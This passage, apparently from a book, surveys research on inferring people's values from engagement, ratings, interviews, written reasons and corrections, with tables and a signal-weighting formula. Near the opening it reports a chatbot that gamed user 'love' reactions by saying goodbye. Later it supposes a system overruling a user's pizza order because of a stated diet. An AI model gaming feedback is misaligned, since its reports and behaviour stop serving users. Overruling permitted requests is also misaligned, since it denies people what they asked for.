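An AI system that relies on a single kind of behaviour to learn values can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions from its users. People tend to give this reaction at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most strongly trained version, which sometimes said it on every turn. The reactions may have reflected real affection, but they also depended on when conversations ended.

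Social media companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

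| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility between political camps | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

*Differences from the most recent posts, in standard deviations.*

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by engagement. By that measure, users preferred the algorithm. But when asked, they said they had little preference overall and would rather see the most recent political posts than the ones the algorithm chose.

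Milli and colleagues then simulated a third ranking, made up of the ten posts each person most wanted out of the 20 or so they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may sincerely want to read insults aimed at their opponents, so learning from stated wishes doesn't guarantee a more civil feed.

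The simulation could choose from only about 20 posts per person, and engagement-based ranking had already selected half of them. With a larger pool, readers might have picked polite posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Abstract priorities and life interviews

Ratings of abstract qualities are easy to collect, and many chatbots let users describe what they want in similar terms. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared such ratings with what people rewarded when they scored chatbot answers. The study used data on 1,396 people who had rated how much they cared about seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and the participant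 scored every answer.

People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measure of it. This mismatch could reflect flaws in the text measures as much as in people's self-knowledge, since a word count is a poor guide to whether an answer is creative.

Concrete requests were more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight when scoring, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their abstract priorities did not predict this weight. "Keep it short" is close to the bottom rung of a ladder, and the bottom rungs also predicted best in the Australian study of meat dishes.

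Knowing about the individual raised the accuracy of predictions about which answers people would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, but six conversations were too few to estimate them well.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. The model asked ten open questions about different areas of psychology, then three to five follow-up questions. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their answers from the transcripts.

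| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the whole interview | 40.0% |

The interview transcripts helped GPT-5 guess people's personality types, but they lacked the information needed to predict how people would answer a dilemma. A different model checked the wrong predictions and, in 85 per cent of cases, found no evidence in the transcript that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. When a transcript did contain relevant evidence, predictions based on it matched the person's answer less often than the majority's answer did. A stronger model than GPT-5 would therefore be unlikely to do much better with the same transcripts.

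A better-known study seems to contradict these results. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built simulations of them. The simulations reproduced participants' answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If participants matched 80 per cent of their earlier answers, a simulation that matched 68 per cent would score 85. Simulations that used only demographic information scored about 70, so the interview added roughly 15 points.

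Interviews add less when the task is to predict how individuals behave with money at stake. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested whether simulations could predict who would be more generous or cooperative in five economic games. Interview-based simulations had an average correlation of 0.11 with people's choices, compared with 0.04 for demographic ones. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated 0.44, so a perfect measure of each person's lasting tendencies could reach only about 0.66 (the square root of 0.44), which is still far above 0.11.

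The failure in Su and colleagues' study suggests that an AI agent shouldn't make moral decisions for someone just because it once had a long talk with them. It doesn't show that asking "why" is useless, because the interviewer asked about people's lives in general, whereas a laddering interviewer starts from a particular choice.

### When points and reasons disagree

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to deal with conflicting signals. It uses data from a 2020 consultation on energy policy, in which the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six policies and explain their choices. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one reason. The paper estimates how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership,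 cooperation, and self-determination.

The researchers needed a table of links, like L in b = Lw, to convert the points people gave to policies into scores for values. They counted a policy as serving a value if at least 20 of the reasons written for it mentioned that value. A person's score for a value was the total number of points they gave to policies that served it.

This table starts out the same for everyone and contains too many links. It links cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so cost-effectiveness ranks first or joint first whatever a participant chose. It also links the two most popular policies, which received half of all points, to all five values, so all five values tie for anyone who divided their points between those two policies.

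Liscio and colleagues compared five rules for estimating a person's ranking of values. The first uses only the points, and the second only counts how often the person's reasons mention each value. The third uses the points and breaks ties with the reasons. The fourth gives reasons priority over points. If someone's reason for a policy mentions one value but omits another that ranks higher, this rule deletes the link between the policy and the omitted value. The fifth compares a person's reasons for different policies. If they cite leadership for one policy and self-determination for another, it treats each value as relevant only to the policy for which they cited it.

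Suppose a resident gives 60 points to a policy of letting the municipality lead and 40 to large-scale energy generation in a few places. Her only written comment is about the first policy. She says that somebody has to take charge, which counts as expressing the value of leadership.

| Value | Score from points alone | Score after her reason overrules them |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
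| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Leadership comes first if her comment is used to break the remaining tie. One sentence has moved cost-effectiveness from joint first to joint last, although she never said money didn't matter.

To judge the rules, two people who knew the consultation read participants' points and reasons and decided which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the two agreed, a combination of the last three rules matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as points alone did. Reasons alone did nearly as well as the combination.

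This is weaker support for trusting reasons than it seems. The evaluators had read the reasons, which named values outright, so they were likely to favor rules that used those reasons. They also agreed with each other on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both made, a kappa of 0.25. Nobody asked the participants whether the estimated rankings were right.

Liscio and colleagues also proposed asking participants about the disagreements, starting with the people whose points and reasons produced rankings that differed most. Each participant would check how a language model had interpreted their reasons, and the model would learn from the corrections. The consultation was already over, so the researchers simulated the participants' answers with the labels annotators had given the reasons. Selecting people by the size of the disagreement worked no better than selecting them at random.

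Missing data is the likely explanation. The method mostly picked people who had written very little, because a ranking based on one or two reasons consists largely of ties and so differs from almost any ranking by points. Large differences were also common. The average distance between rankings was 8.0 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 20 (reversed), and unrelated rankings without ties would average 10.

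### How much weight each signal should get

If two signals measure the same thing, a learner can do better than pick one of them. Suppose a survey and a set of choices both estimate how much someone cares about health, and neither is biased. The survey's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and those of the choices have a standard deviation of 2. The weighted average with the smallest error gives the survey a weight of

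w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and gives the choices the rest. Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, w = 4/5, so the survey gets 0.8 and the choices get 0.2. The average has an error of about 0.89, slightly better than the survey alone.

If the errors correlate at 0.5, w = (4 − 1)/(5 − 2) = 1. The survey gets all the weight and the choices add nothing, although they still contain information about health. A learner that wrongly treated the errors as independent and kept the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would have an error of about 1.06, more than if it had used the survey alone. Errors can easily correlate. For example, someone who wants to seem health-conscious may exaggerate on a survey and also buy healthier food when they know a researcher will see the receipt.

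Weighting the signals can't help when they measure different things. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 7, a person thinks health should matter at level 6 but wants it only at level 2 when choosing lunch. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the system arrives at 5.2, which matches neither level. More data would only make the estimate of 5.2 more certain. The system would do better to store both levels and decide which one applies to the task.

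### Which signal should have authority

Deciding which number applies is partly a moral question. One argument for trusting choices is that they involve trade-offs. A person who pays extra for healthy food gives up something else for it, while anyone can rate health 7 out of 7 without giving up anything. A system that overrules what people do because of what they once said could also become overbearing, for example by refusing to order pizza for a user who had mentioned a diet.

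People don't always approve of their own choices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone learning a new subject who keeps asking a chatbot for direct answers. A system that learns from these requests will supply the answers, and the student may finish the homework without learning much. The system can also shape the choices it learns from. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking algorithm shows them, so even a feed of accounts they chose to follow partly reflects what the algorithm showed them earlier.

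A defender of choices can reply that the student can also choose to turn on a setting that withholds answers, which is a sacrifice the night before a deadline. This is a good reply, but it requires the system to offer such settings and to do more than count choices, because it must give one deliberate decision more weight than a hundred quick requests.

The case for trusting considered reasons rests on what it means to value something. Liscio and colleagues follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Someone who values privacy will think about privacy when a decision affects it. If they explain the decision without mentioning privacy, that is some evidence that it played no part. Reasons also help predict what people will want when circumstances change, as with the two shoppers who read that organic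 yoghurt was no healthier.

One objection to trusting people's stated reasons is that people invent them, as the stocking and jam experiments found. Liscio and colleagues accept that many moral choices may come from intuition, and they restrict their argument to decisions that people have deliberated about. Even then, failing to mention a value is weak evidence that someone doesn't hold it, because people leave out values that the topic doesn't bring to mind. Considered reasons may also express what people think they ought to want, which matters if the system then holds them to it.

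The third position is that the system should ask the person. If the system has misread them, they can correct it, and if they are inconsistent, they can decide which side to change. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one such system. It shows a user varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour, asks for feedback and prompts the user to reflect on what they value, repeating these steps until the user confirms that their view is stable. The system then asks about examples where it is uncertain, and a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

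Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a simpler version in two experiments with about 450 people each. Participants made 20 choices between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. After each choice, some of them saw three guesses about their preferences, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could only confirm or remove each guess, and another could choose a level from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much this feedback improved predictions of the person's other choices, compared with learning from choices alone.

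| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

*Percentage points of accuracy. The fall of 0.7 is not statistically significant.*

Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, so they are a useful complement to behavioural data, which accumulates slowly for a new user.

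A user's approval doesn't show that a system has understood them. In the film study, people who confirmed or removed guesses about their tastes clearly preferred the resulting summary, although it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because they had helped to write it. It could also have described the films they would like to enjoy, in which case predicting their choices is the wrong test. The choice blindness experiments suggest that some people would even approve of a summary that was plainly wrong.

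Answering questions also takes users effort. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that preferences people state directly are informative but sparse, and users who face constant questions will start to click through them. A system can reduce this burden by asking only when its competing explanations of a choice would lead it to act differently. The shopping assistant doesn't need to know whether its user buys organic yoghurt for health or for nature as long as the shop has her usual brand. But if the only organic yoghurt left was flown in from another continent, the two explanations call for different orders, so the question is worth her time.
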